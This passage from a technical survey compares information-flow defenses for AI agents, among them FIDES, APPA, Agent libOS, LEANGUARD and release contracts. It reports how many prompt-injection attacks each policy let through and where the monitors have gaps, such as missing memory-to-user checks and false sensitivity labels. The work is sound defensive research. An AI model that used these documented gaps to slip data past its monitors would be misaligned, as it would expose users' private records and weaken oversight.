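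The comparison with FIDES depends heavily on how FIDES was configured. Kravchenko and colleagues wrote the FIDES policies themselves, and those policies lacked several rules that Bench-Corp tests, such as sending an announcement only once or only to an exact list of recipients. On Bench-Corp, FIDES let through nearly as many attacks as the permissive policy, as one would expect if the relevant rules were missing.

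On AgentThreatBench, 103 of the 104 attacks that succeeded against the simpler FIDES setup came from memory tasks under the chaos prompts. Its policy didn't check what passed from the agent's memory to the user. The missing check also let this setup complete all 150 memory tasks under ordinary prompts, while APPA completed 71. With a stricter policy, FIDES could have stopped many of those attacks but would probably have completed fewer tasks.

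A smaller test is more relevant to narrow release. Each agent had to deliver some records to people entitled to them and withhold others. APPA withheld all 30 unauthorized deliveries and made 24 of the 30 authorized ones. Both FIDES setups withheld all 60 deliveries, including the authorized ones, because their policies didn't link each record to its permitted recipients.

Other FIDES policies can be looser. A sample policy from Microsoft allows a chat message whenever nothing untrusted has influenced the conversation, even if some recipients have no access to the source (a form of robust declassification). Otherwise, it checks whether everyone in the channel may read the content, and if not, it asks the user and lists who would gain access. If applied to email, this policy could let the office agent write to the caterer despite the false label, as long as the agent had taken in nothing untrusted.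 It would also let the agent send a payroll figure it had included by mistake.

### Approvals that work only once

A single-use approval has to match exactly what the person approved. *Agent libOS* ties its one-time release to the content, the recipient and the versions of the source files. If someone edits the closing list after the manager approves the email, the release no longer applies. LEANGUARD, the monitor from Sankar and colleagues, ties each confirmation to the action, its arguments, the current state of the data and the details the user saw.

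Both designs also handle cases where it's unclear whether an action went through. If the mail server stops responding halfway, Agent libOS treats the release as used and doesn't retry automatically. LEANGUARD reserves the action before the tool runs and keeps the reservation if the outcome is unknown. One approval therefore can't produce two emails, though the manager may have to approve the email again.

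How much such approvals interfere with harmless tasks depends mostly on whether anyone is available to give them. Sankar and colleagues tested LEANGUARD with five Qwen models on DTap, a benchmark of attacks on agents. The agents could read a customer's records but had no permission to change anything and received no confirmations. The success rate fell from 57.9% to 5.9% for attacks through direct instructions and from 53.1% to 12.5% for harmless tasks. On harmless telecom tasks, which seldom require changes, it stayed at about 75%. Most of the drop on harmless tasks therefore came from requiring permissions that nobody could grant.

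On τ²-bench, a set of customer-service tasks, a separate model took the place of the confirmation screen. Agents completed 72.7% of tasks without LEANGUARD, 68.9% when it only refused calls, and 70.9% when it also explained which rule had failed. The gap between 72.7% and 70.9% could be due to chance. Since a model generated the confirmations, the test provides little evidence about how carefully people would give them.

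The explanations helped only slightly. With them, agents later completed 9.1% of the blocked actions after meeting the missing requirement, compared with 5.5% without them. Many of the other blocked actions should never have gone through, so a low completion rate isn't necessarily a failure.

LEANGUARD can also search for a small change that would make a blocked call acceptable. In a replay of blocked calls, it found such a change for 88 of the 252 calls that failed because of a wrong argument, such as a refund to the wrong payment method. This method can't fix an email blocked by a sticky flag, because the block depends on what the agent has read, not on the email's wording.

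The published tests of Agent libOS are smaller. All 33 tasks in its main evaluation succeeded, and there were no unauthorized actions in 119 checks and no wrong refusals in another 119. The results are specific to that setup and do not isolate the effect of one-time releases.

Single-use approval suits a true flag better than a false one. If the agent has read the closing list, the manager has good reason to check each outgoing email. But if it has read only the holiday calendar, the manager must still approve every later email, which protects nothing and adds to approval fatigue.

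### Limits on what happens after a release

An approved date can end up in a log, a summary or the agent's long-term memory, and leave from there later. Xu, Fan and colleagues (2026), in *MNC*, address this by attaching a contract to each piece of released information. The contract has six parts:

c = (p, r, F, ℓ, φ, μ)

The limits on the information specify its purpose, recipient, permitted fields and lifetime (ℓ), where it may go next (including logs), and whether the agent may store it in memory. Anything derived from the information must have limits at least as strict.

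In the office, one agent might read the closing list and another might write to suppliers. The contract could allow the second agent to receive one date, only to reschedule a lunch, and forbid it from storing the date or forwarding it to other agents. The application proposes several versions of the message, and the system chooses the least revealing one that is still enough for the task.

Xu and colleagues tested the contract by releasing identical text with and without it. Without the contract, 99.9% of forbidden later uses, such as forwarding the text or retrieving it after it had expired, went through. With it, 0.4% did, and 99.6% of legitimate deliveries still arrived. A simpler monitor let through 0.8% of forbidden uses, so most of the benefit seems to come from enforcing any limits at all.

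In a larger test with three models of 7 to 8 billion parameters, agents using the contracts completed 56.7% of tasks, compared with 37.3% when they shared everything. Seeing the internal messages improved an attacker's guesses about the private data by 32.6 percentage points with full sharing and by 3.5 points with contracts. A fixed short message without a contract also limited the improvement to 3.5 points, so the contract mainly helped by controlling what happened to the information afterwards.

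An extended version of the system also sets a budget for the total risk from repeated disclosures, the safeguard that was missing for a series of yes-or-no answers. The tightest budget tested held the attacker's gain to 1.2 points, but agents completed only 42.1% of tasks. With a budget ten times as large, agents completed 56.7% of tasks and the attacker's gain rose to 4.8 points.

The monitor can enforce these limits only where it controls the next step. For example, it can stop another agent in the office from storing the date but can't stop the caterer from forwarding the email. The results also depend on the application proposing a suitable message, and the trials compared the system with simplified versions of other defenses, not with FIDES itself.

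### Which designs address a false label

Most of these designs let some work continue but leave the calendar marked as sensitive:

| Design | Street address to the client | Holiday date to the caterer | Calendar's false label |
|---|---|---|---|
| Single-use approval | Goes out with its own approval | Goes out with its own approval | Remains |
| Branch started before the read | Goes out if the answer leaves the parent's label unchanged | Goes out if the policy releases the answer | Remains |
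| Hidden variable | Goes out if the design hides private data | Blocked, or needs approval | Remains |
| Influence-based labels | Goes out | Blocked, or needs approval | Remains |
| Cast on an unlabeled calendar | Goes out if the cast may label it public | Goes out if the cast may label it public | Never arises |
| Permission to lower an item's label | Goes out once nothing else carries the old label | Goes out once nothing else carries the old label | Corrected |
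| Label supplied by the source | Goes out | Goes out | Never arises |

The contracts from Xu and colleagues are workarounds because they control what leaves a protected source but don't check whether the source should have been protected. APPA's sanitizers are also workarounds, since they can release a clean copy of the date but don't correct the original.

Only *Agent libOS*'s permission to lower an item's label corrects a label that is already wrong. The agent's ordinary memory tools can't request this permission, and the system's operator has to grant it for one named item, so it is far narrower than a "clear" button. Any notes made from the calendar would presumably still need their own corrections.

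Two of the designs prevent the false label. In APPA, the calendar can be left unlabeled, and a cast can then determine its label when the agent first tries to send something, if the ceiling allows a public label. In the other design, the source supplies the label. Microsoft and GitHub have extended GitHub's tool server so that files from public repositories arrive marked "public", even though the agent reaches them through an authenticated service. A calendar service that did the same would prevent the office agent's false flag every morning, as long as its labels were correct.

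None of these trials measured how well a design handles false labels. Bench-Corp could be adapted to test this by applying the confidential label to a public file in some runs and to a truly confidential file in others. The useful measurements would be how many approvals each false label adds and how often the same procedure releases the confidential file.
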